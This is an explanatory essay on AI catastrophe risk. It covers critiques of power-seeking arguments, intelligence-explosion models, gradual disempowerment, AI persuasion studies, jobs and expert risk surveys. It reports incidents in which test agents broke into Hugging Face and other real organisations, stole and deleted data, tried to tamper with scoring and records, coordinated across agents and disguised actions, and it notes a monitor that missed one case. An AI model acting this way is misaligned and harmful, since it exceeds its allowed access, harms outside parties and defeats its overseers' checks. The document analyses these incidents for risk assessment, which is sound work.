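In a critique published in June 2026, David Thorstad accepts much of this but denies that it leads to catastrophe. He separates three claims that he thinks writers tend to treat as one. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve many goals. A stronger one is that many intelligent agents would pursue power. The argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad would benefit from more money, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

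He makes three objections to the use of Turner and colleagues' theorem. One is that the theorem concerns the wrong thing. In the theorem, "power" means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save whales would seek it too. The result about shutdown explains at most why a system already determined to take over would resist being switched off.

Thorstad also thinks the threat would be easy to remove if the theorem described it correctly. Engineers could replace the single "off" state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the theorem's logic, most agents would choose to go there because it offers the most options. But if a sensible agent would treat Dreamland as another way of being switched off, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents would do.

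Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them. Someone deciding whether to help an old woman across the street or rob her could also blackmail or murder her. These extra options increase the number of possible value systems that favour a crime, but they hardly make the person more likely to commit one, because upbringing does not produce values at random, just as an AI system's training does not.

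Thorstad accepts that training will give systems somewhat mistaken aims, but sees no good reason to expect mistakes so big that a system would be willing to disempower humanity in pursuit of its aims. Stuart Russell once imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer quickly and gave everyone tumours so that it could test more drugs. Thorstad gave the same task to GPT-4o, by then an old model, and it refused to consider the idea and gave sound moral reasons. He argues that systems which understand instructions this well are much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal.

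### What a defender can answer

A defender can drop the theorem and still argue that a system has an incentive to avoid shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to a related critique by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that instrumental convergence produces only a bias towards certain choices. The paper argues that there is no need to average over possible goals. If a particular goal takes time to achieve, an early shutdown reduces the chance of achieving it, as a matter of logic. But the paper concedes that this argument does not predict what a system will do, because it does not show how strong the incentive is compared with whatever else the system values.

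The number of systems that have to go wrong also matters. Thorstad's strongest claim is about "a wide range of intelligent agents", whereas Carlsmith's premise requires only that some misaligned systems will seek power. If companies run millions of agents, a rare failure could be enough to satisfy that premise, and copies of one model are likely to share the same flaw. A defender of the argument would then need to show that a few such systems could overcome the people and well-behaved systems working against them, so the argument would depend more on step 4.

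Thorstad's point about training is correct, but it doesn't show which values training favours. Companies reward agents for finishing long and difficult tasks, and Paul Christiano fears that this also rewards gathering resources and undermining human control. His claim is about particular training methods, and researchers can test it only by observing how the resulting systems behave. GPT-4o's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how an agent behaves many hours into a task it cannot complete.

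Thorstad has the stronger case in the purely theoretical dispute. Nobody has shown that catastrophe follows from the idea of a goal-directed agent alone, and the theorem isn't enough to support Yudkowsky and Soares' near-certainty. But Thorstad's critique doesn't show that the systems companies are now building are safe.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident so far began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI started testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, later sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. Their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the main outside account.

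OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but they shared an internal service for installing software that let them see one another's activity. The test's designers had also not realised that some of the tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and one of them used the shared service to set up a message board. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Some organised the work of others, and one sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active.

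Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. However, they expected the scoring program to read the record of their actions and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to tamper with the targets, the records or the scoring. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scoring worked. About 700 agents joined the attack, although they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. OpenAI's models had reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to evade, and the agents would have passed with the flags they already had.

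The incident is good evidence for a modest form of instrumental convergence. The agents gained access to another company's computers and altered their own records in pursuit of a score, though nobody had asked them to do either. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked, an agent had disguised what it was doing, always on a small scale.

The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems want power or survival for its own sake. The agents were trying to pass a test that people had set. Some even risked failing their own tasks in experiments that would help the group, which fits poorly with the idea that they put their own survival first. The test also called for hacking, so the incident is a poor guide to how often agents would behave this way in ordinary office work.

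Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Earlier incidents during training were outside their remit, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though they say the removals did not affect their conclusions. They also admit they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their decisions about the text.

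The report also does not show what in the training produced this behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks outsiders would need access to find out that includes running the models in similar situations, searching the training data for earlier cases and, ideally, retraining models with parts of the data removed. Until someone does this work, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a small change in training would prevent a repeat.

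### Anthropic's break-ins

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reported that in six of those runs its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It later found a fourth incident, from January. An outside firm had built all the tests. Because of a misunderstanding between the firm and Anthropic, the tests were connected to the internet, although the models were told in their instructions that they had no access. The instructions also did not limit where a model could look for the flag. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that block hacking in its released products.

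| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has examined this case less closely |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real in all four runs and continued |
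| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In July, Anthropic first said that these were closer to operational failures than model failures, because the models had apparently believed that everything was simulated. By September it had changed its mind, and it now describes two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, in which it keeps working on a task even when this could cause harm.

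The change came from experiments on the recorded runs, in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 at chosen points and altered the evidence it was given. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed separate copies of the model the same outputs one at a time, without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The internal research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

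Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. So it gave the right moral answer, much as GPT-4o did for Thorstad, and then acted against it. This seriously weakens the argument that a good understanding of morality will keep a system from behaving badly.

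In other respects the findings favour Thorstad. Anthropic found no aim beyond the assigned exercise, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide anything. The company was investigating its own products, but it has agreed to let METR examine the cases independently.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. This suggests that training can reduce the problem. However, the newer models always correctly stated first that their environment was simulated, so the result may not apply to real systems.

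In August the UK AI Security Institute also reported unsanctioned agent behaviour during its own cyber testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic plans to analyse those transcripts. Until it does, nobody can know whether the same two faults were involved. Like the companies' incidents, this one happened in a cyber test, so it is weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use.

Yann LeCun attributes this year's incidents mainly to engineering failures, and in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, people had left something open or broken. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. These views are compatible, because isolation would have stopped these attacks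 without changing the models' tendency to attempt them.

### Could people have stopped them?

None of this shows that people cannot stop AI systems. The attack on Hugging Face subsided once many of the agents' runs had ended, and each of Anthropic's runs finished after 10 to 34 hours of work. Both companies later paused some of their testing and training. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents inside four leading companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations early in the year, but could not have protected them against a determined effort to shut them down.

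The problem in these incidents was detecting them, and an off switch is no use to people who do not know that anything is wrong. Anthropic found its January incident only in August, and the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not detected the break-ins. Anthropic also tested a new automated monitor that checks models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor, too, to treat the environment as simulated.

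To become unstoppable, a system would have to spread beyond its developer's computers, keep itself running there and survive attempts to remove it. No incident so far has come close to this, so step 4 is the most speculative part of the argument. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. The claim that it was a major warning is easier to support than the claim that it may be the last, which depends on how quickly the systems improve.

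### AI that builds better AI

AI might improve very quickly if it took over the work of improving AI. I. J. Good described such an intelligence explosion in 1965. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether one could now happen, with AI compressing years of its own progress into months or less. Its authors, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, conclude that this is possible, but they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

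In this feedback loop, AI systems do part of the research, effectively adding researchers. The larger workforce develops better systems, which can do more of the research, faster. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software improvements because a company can put a better model to work almost at once, whereas chip factories and data centres take years to build.

AI systems could do the work of far more researchers than the thousands that leading companies employ. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate around 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and a model uses very roughly 500,000 tokens on work that would take a human researcher a day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that a system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, but it might well cost more.

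More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because discoveries get harder as people use up the easy ones. Economists describe this relationship with a number, r. If research effort doubles, software quality eventually doubles r times. Once AI does all the research, better software also means proportionally more research effort. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, because each improvement provides more than enough research effort to achieve the next, and gradually fades if r is below 1.

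Chan and colleagues express this in an equation for the quality of the software, A:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is research effort, λ measures how much more a larger workforce achieves, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With full automation, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is r.

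An earlier study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated these numbers for three areas of AI research, and the averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these averages, each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is by then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

This result depends heavily on r, which is uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide and extend below 1 in two of the three areas. If r were 0.73, near the bottom of one of those intervals, and β stayed the same, the nine doublings would take about eight years, each taking longer than the last. Past estimates may also be too high, because companies were rapidly adding computing power in those years, which may account for some of the gains credited to better software.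 But most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, and including them would raise r.

There are other obstacles too:

- **Computing power.** Researchers need it to test ideas. If experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Nobody knows whether they do.
- **Data.** AI systems can generate their own practice material in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. In biology they may have to wait for slow and costly experiments.
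- **Tasks that resist automation.** Even a few could hold up the rest, and researchers lack data on which these will be.
- **Time.** A large training run can take three months or more, however clever the system that designed it.

Toby Ord gives more weight to the last of these. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he argues that others have neglected an important factor, the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes. He finds that runaway growth, which would become infinite on a particular date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. But he also identifies patterns of growth that are faster than exponential without being runaway, and these could be fast enough to cause trouble.

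### How much research does AI do now?

Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of its research and development that Claude "leads", meaning completes with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. By May, AI was also writing more than 80% of the company's approved code. Given these figures, it is hard to argue that AI is only a minor aid to its own development.

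If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, with no tasks overlapping, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the speed. The 26% figure is therefore consistent with Anthropic's report that it has found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress. The figure is also uncertain, because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The speed of progress is a better guide to whether feedback has taken hold, and by that measure it has not done so yet.

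Tom Cunningham and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in July, in *The economics of recursive self-improvement*. They ask when AI would be enough to keep progress accelerating with no growth in human staff or in computing power for training. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, they found that productivity gains have not reached that point, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. The change could be hard to foresee, because AI might gradually take over more of the work for a long time with modest effects on speed, until few tasks remained to slow the rest.

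Researchers do not agree on what to measure when tracking the automation of AI research, and there is little clarity about what data they would need. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it produces from a given amount of computing power. A company could improve rapidly on the second measure by running its existing models on less computing power, while people still did all the tasks that the models could not.

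Many signs also suggest that people are still necessary. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat or misrepresent their work. A research team that had to check everything for such faults would lose some of the time it had saved by using AI.

Automating research would also make loss of control more likely if a company responded by checking less. Chan and colleagues expect that as people take part in less of the research, they will have fewer opportunities to find mistakes and eventually lose the expertise to do so. A misaligned system that helped to train its successor could pass on its aims, intentionally or not, and the people supervising it might no longer understand the work well enough to notice.

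## Could AI do lasting damage to society without an attack or a rogue system?

People could lose control of society even if every AI system did what its owner wanted and every owner obeyed the law. A company can legally replace its clerks with software, a police force can buy drones, and a party can use a chatbot to text voters, but many such decisions together could do lasting damage. People who warn about this fear that power will end up in very few hands, that humans will slowly lose influence over their own institutions, that machines will sway public opinion, and that work will disappear. Researchers have measured persuasion and employment directly, but the fears about concentrated power and lost influence rest mainly on argument and historical comparison.

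### Governments that need fewer people

Every government depends on people who could refuse to cooperate. In August 1991 a coup by hardliners against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes three things that governments need from citizens: tax revenue, recruits for the police and army, and people to write, interpret and enforce the law. Even a dictator has to staff his security services, so he cannot treat the communities he recruits from too badly.

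AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens. A government funded by taxes on automated companies has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content. It could use drones to fire on a crowd when soldiers might refuse, and automated surveillance could help it break up a protest before it grows. Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to that of "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

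AI could do lasting damage to society without anyone plotting a takeover. For example, a democratic government might automate much of its police force, with parliament's approval, to save money and reduce corruption. A later leader would then inherit a force with hardly anyone who could disobey him.

Bengio expects that the few organisations and countries that can afford the most advanced systems will gain economic, political and military power, Al-Sibai reported in *Godfather of AI Warns of Powerful People*. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he writes that severe threats to democracies deserve much more attention than they get. According to Mediafax, he sees the contests between the United States and China and between companies as struggles for dominance.

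This danger is among the most severe because such a regime might never end. Dictatorships have fallen when soldiers changed sides or when citizens stopped working and filled the streets, but these actions work only against a ruler who needs people. If a ruler could do without soldiers and workers, the regime might be impossible to remove. Grey and Segerie count that outcome as an existential catastrophe even if most people survive it.

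A ruler would still need engineers and technicians, who could also refuse, but a small group is easier to bribe or intimidate than an army. Developers could build systems that reject unlawful orders, much as current models reject some requests. This would protect the public only if the ruler could not have the systems retrained, so it matters who has the legal right to alter them.

The economist Kaushik Basu wants to curb the concentration of wealth in big technology companies. In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, he observes that atomic bombs have been used in war only when one country, the United States, had them, and suggests that a monopoly on AI may be dangerous for the same reason. One case is weak evidence, and if more groups have the most capable systems, more could misuse them, for instance to develop a pathogen. Measures against concentrated power can therefore conflict with measures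 against misuse.

### How institutions could stop serving people

Someone who buys a cup of coffee relies on farmers, hauliers and baristas, most of whom she has never met. They supply it because she can pay, and she can pay because somebody else needs her work. Kulveit and colleagues base their larger argument on this mutual dependence. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output goes to workers' pay, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for other people.

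People keep institutions useful to them partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. They also influence institutions without trying, because businesses and states cannot function without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence is easy to underrate, since nobody has seen a society without it. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. If AI could do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, strikers would lose their leverage and consumers would have less to spend, so businesses would have less reason to produce what people want.

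Competition would drive the change. A company that requires human approval for every decision may lose business to one that does not, and a government faces similar pressure from rival states. Managers and ministers could follow the trend even if they regretted it.

Trouble in one institution could then spread to others. Companies that automation made richer could spend the money on lobbying and advertising to weaken the laws that restrain them, as tobacco companies did for decades. Culture could also drift. In the past, ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to die out with those communities, but an ideology that AI systems produced and passed on would not face this limit.

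Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people grow richer but have little say in what the economy produces or what governments decide. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities, much as in Critch and Tsimerman's story about solar panels replacing crops. Rising wages would not prove that people are safe, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

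### Can law and voters adapt?

The obvious objection is that people would notice the damage and use the law to stop it. Voters could tax automated companies and share out the proceeds, or insist on human judges and police officers. Retired people already have political influence without working, because governments want their votes. Oil income also doesn't have to corrupt a state. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

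Kulveit and colleagues answer that such remedies only shift the burden, because citizens who live on payments from the state depend on it while it no longer depends on them. This is a weakness in any plan that relies on redistribution alone, but it does not show that democracies would give up their elections. Norway's history suggests that the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a great deal. However, retired people's votes count only because working-age officials and soldiers accept election results. The case for relying on elections is therefore most convincing while people still hold those posts, which is a reason to settle the rules early.

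*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios in which people gradually lose power as AI advances, noting that they all assume the advance is uninterrupted. A financial crash, a scandal or a long technical delay would give voters a chance to respond, and the worst outcome would follow only if they missed or wasted every such chance.

Direct evidence is sparse. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to find tumours unaided had dropped by 6% three months after they began working with AI. People need skills like this to check an AI system's work, but a small decline in one skill is far less serious than a society losing the ability to govern itself. Bengio and colleagues call effects on that scale "highly speculative" and note that researchers lack methods for measuring them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with indicators such as the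 share of major business decisions that AI systems make.

Testing a model before release would probably not reveal the problem, because no single system or event causes it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore assigns much of the work to later stages, such as managing how AI enters the economy and making sure people's basic needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

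At least one company leader now speaks in similar terms. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November 2026 that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He thought a good future probably required the whole industry to leave its "default path".

### A chatbot against debate champions

Voters can correct a bad trend only if they can judge it for themselves, and AI might interfere with their judgement too. Bengio warns in The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* that AI agents could form a personal connection with people and persuade them to act in ways that are not good for everyone. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and two other universities have compared AI's persuasiveness with that of skilled people.

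*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated it again. The discussions typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

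The human experts were experienced and had good reasons to try hard. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

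| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length. Without those limits, it wrote an average of 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54.

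Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to the amount of information the AI gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and 12 when restricted. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell true claims from false ones. A campaign that floods people with claims may therefore be almost as persuasive even if many of them are wrong.

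The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a canvasser increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and talking to an AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

### From a conversation to an election

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They also found no remaining effect on donations.

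A campaign would first have to get people to talk, and many voters would ignore a stranger's message. If it held such conversations with 5% of the electorate, and those voters responded as the participants did, average opinion across the electorate would shift by about 0.6 points at first, falling to 0.1 after some months. That could matter in a very close vote, especially if the conversations happened in the final week. But the opposing campaign could use AI too, and a small change of opinion about one policy may not change anyone's vote.

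Everyday use of chatbots may have more influence than a single message. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to them each week, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. If they do, power could pass to the companies that supply the models, even if everyone had equal access, because those companies decide which positions a model will argue for. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with rich rivals, and accurate information could leave voters better informed.

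### Jobs, and why some of the calls list them

The Red Lines call warns of mass unemployment as well as engineered pandemics. Work gives most people their income and much of their bargaining power, so mass unemployment could begin the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Grey and Segerie add that such job losses could destabilise entire economies and lead to political upheaval.

Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that have so far found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. Work has changed for some narrower groups. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform were down 2% and writers' monthly earnings were down 5.2%. Another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%.

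Young people in jobs that AI can partly do have fared worse. Mediafax reports that Natalie Foster of the Economic Security Project, an American non-profit, cites a Stanford study that found employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in these jobs had fallen 19% since 2022. Bengio and colleagues also report that employment of younger workers in American jobs exposed to AI has fallen since ChatGPT's release, while employment of older workers has held steady or risen. In Britain, firms highly exposed to AI have slowed their hiring, particularly for junior posts.

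The figures for young workers and for the whole economy are compatible. If these young workers made up 2% of the workforce, losing 19% of their jobs would reduce total employment by less than 0.4%, even if none of them found other work. A national study could easily miss a change that small. How much of the loss AI caused is uncertain, because most researchers estimate which jobs AI could affect and have little data on who uses it. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, which may have discouraged hiring in some of the same industries.

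Present figures are a poor guide to what would happen if AI could do nearly every job. Earlier waves of automation caused serious hardship for displaced workers, but many workers' wages later rose strongly. Some economists expect the same again, while others think wages and employment could fall sharply once AI outperforms people at almost everything. Much of their disagreement is about how capable AI will become and how quickly. Foster does not think the loss of whole professions is inevitable, but she worries that new jobs may lack the protections of the old ones.

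### Which of these could a society recover from?

Mass unemployment across several large economies could reach Grey and Segerie's catastrophic threshold of a tenth of humanity, if the count includes families who depend on the lost wages. It would cause poverty and unrest more than deaths, and countries have recovered from depressions before. Current employment figures are nowhere near this level.

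Persuasion and false information are less likely to do lasting damage by themselves, although they could contribute to something that does, such as a war. An election won with false claims can do great harm, but voters can reverse the result if the next election is free and they can still find out what happened.

Concentrated power and gradual disempowerment could be existential risks because they would leave society unable to recover. A government that used AI to watch and control hundreds of millions of people would count as catastrophic, and as existential if nobody could ever remove it. Unemployment and manipulated opinion would be most dangerous if a government or company used them to gain powers that voters could not take back.

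## How likely, and how soon, do experts think a catastrophe is?

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so researchers can't estimate its probability from past cases and have asked experts for their opinions instead. The answers run from below 0.01% to 99.99%, partly because people are answering different questions. Some estimate the chance that everyone dies and others the chance of a very expensive failure, over periods ranging from three years to the whole of the future.

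### A panel of 272 specialists

For the most detailed survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

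Saeri and colleagues recruited panellists by emailing people from a database they had compiled, asking those people to nominate colleagues, opening a public form for self-nomination, and approaching others through professional networks. They could track the response only for the first two routes, where 163 of the 826 people they invited completed the survey. Panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Universities employed 102 of the panellists, governments 12 and frontier AI companies 9.

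Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the difficulty of understanding AI systems. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue existing practices and add no protections specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

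The panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, it was still above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
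| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | between 5% and 10% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). Panellists expected mitigation to help most with some of the risks they had rated highest. Saeri and colleagues could not tell whether panellists thought those risks were easier to reduce or whether high figures had more room to fall. The researchers had also described the second scenario very briefly, so panellists may have imagined quite different policies.

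The panel judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose models. It considered information, finance and national security the most exposed sectors. The panellists agreed less about priorities. When all of them chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which only 27% picked.

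### What counted as catastrophic

The most severe level had a separate definition for each of ten kinds of harm, and an outcome could qualify under any of them:

- more than a million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity;
- financial losses of $100 billion or more;
- property damage of $100 billion or more;
- the collapse of infrastructure across a continent or the world;
- environmental devastation across at least a continent;
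- societal breakdown, such as civil war or a general inability to tell what is true;
- systematic oppression on a global scale;
- the complete abolition of rights, affecting millions of people across continents;
- the collapse of democracy worldwide, or authoritarian rule that nobody can end;
- a total surveillance state, or the loss of privacy worldwide.

An expert could therefore put the chance of catastrophe at 20% without expecting any deaths. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year.

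The published scale does not specify whether losses add up over the five years. If they do, ordinary crime comes close to the threshold. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion. Much of that crime would happen without AI, but the example shows how far this definition is from Grey and Segerie's, which requires harm to a tenth of humanity.

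The scale also groups together harms that may not be equally bad. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule, which their scale puts alongside one million deaths, might be as bad as 100 million. The panel's figures are more useful for comparing risks than for forecasting mass death, and even the comparisons are rough because the intervals for all the risks in the table overlap.

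### Why the 18 risks do not add up

Someone who reads that 18 risks each have a 10% chance may conclude that a catastrophe is almost certain. If the risks were independent, so that one happening didn't change the chance of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%, because the chance of avoiding all 18 would be 0.9 to the power of 18, or about 15%.

These risks are probably not independent. If developers race and cut corners, for example, both misalignment and misuse become more likely. The table shows how much this matters, using invented cases in which every risk still has a 10% chance.

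| How the 18 risks are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| Independent | 85% |
| Partly linked: a 20% chance of a dangerous world, where each risk has a 42% chance; otherwise each has a 2% chance | 44% |
| Strongly linked: a 20% chance of a dangerous world, where each risk has a 50% chance; otherwise none happens | 20% |
| All happen together or not at all | 10% |

The panel's own figures imply a somewhat higher minimum of 21.5%, because the chance of at least one catastrophe cannot be lower than the chance of the most likely one. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for an overall figure, and their university's announcement, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), warns against deriving one. The categories also overlap, so a single event could count twice. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would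 belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

Neil Thompson, who worked on the study, told MIT Sloan that the nuclear power and aviation industries would consider risks this large intolerable. Engineers in those industries can estimate risk from long records of failed parts and near misses, but the panel had only its members' judgement. Those members specialise in AI risk, some volunteered, and each rated the risks closest to their own work. Saeri and colleagues concede that such people may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes a much higher probability than "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) do.

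### What AI researchers answer

A broader group of researchers is also worried, though most do not study risk. The research group AI Impacts ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The best-known survey question concerns the chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no time limit.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Among the 1,321 who answered one version of the question about how likely a catastrophe is, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%.

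The median doubled, but opinion probably changed much less. The mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift can move the median from one popular answer to the next. In the 2024 survey, 51% of researchers answered 10% or more. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

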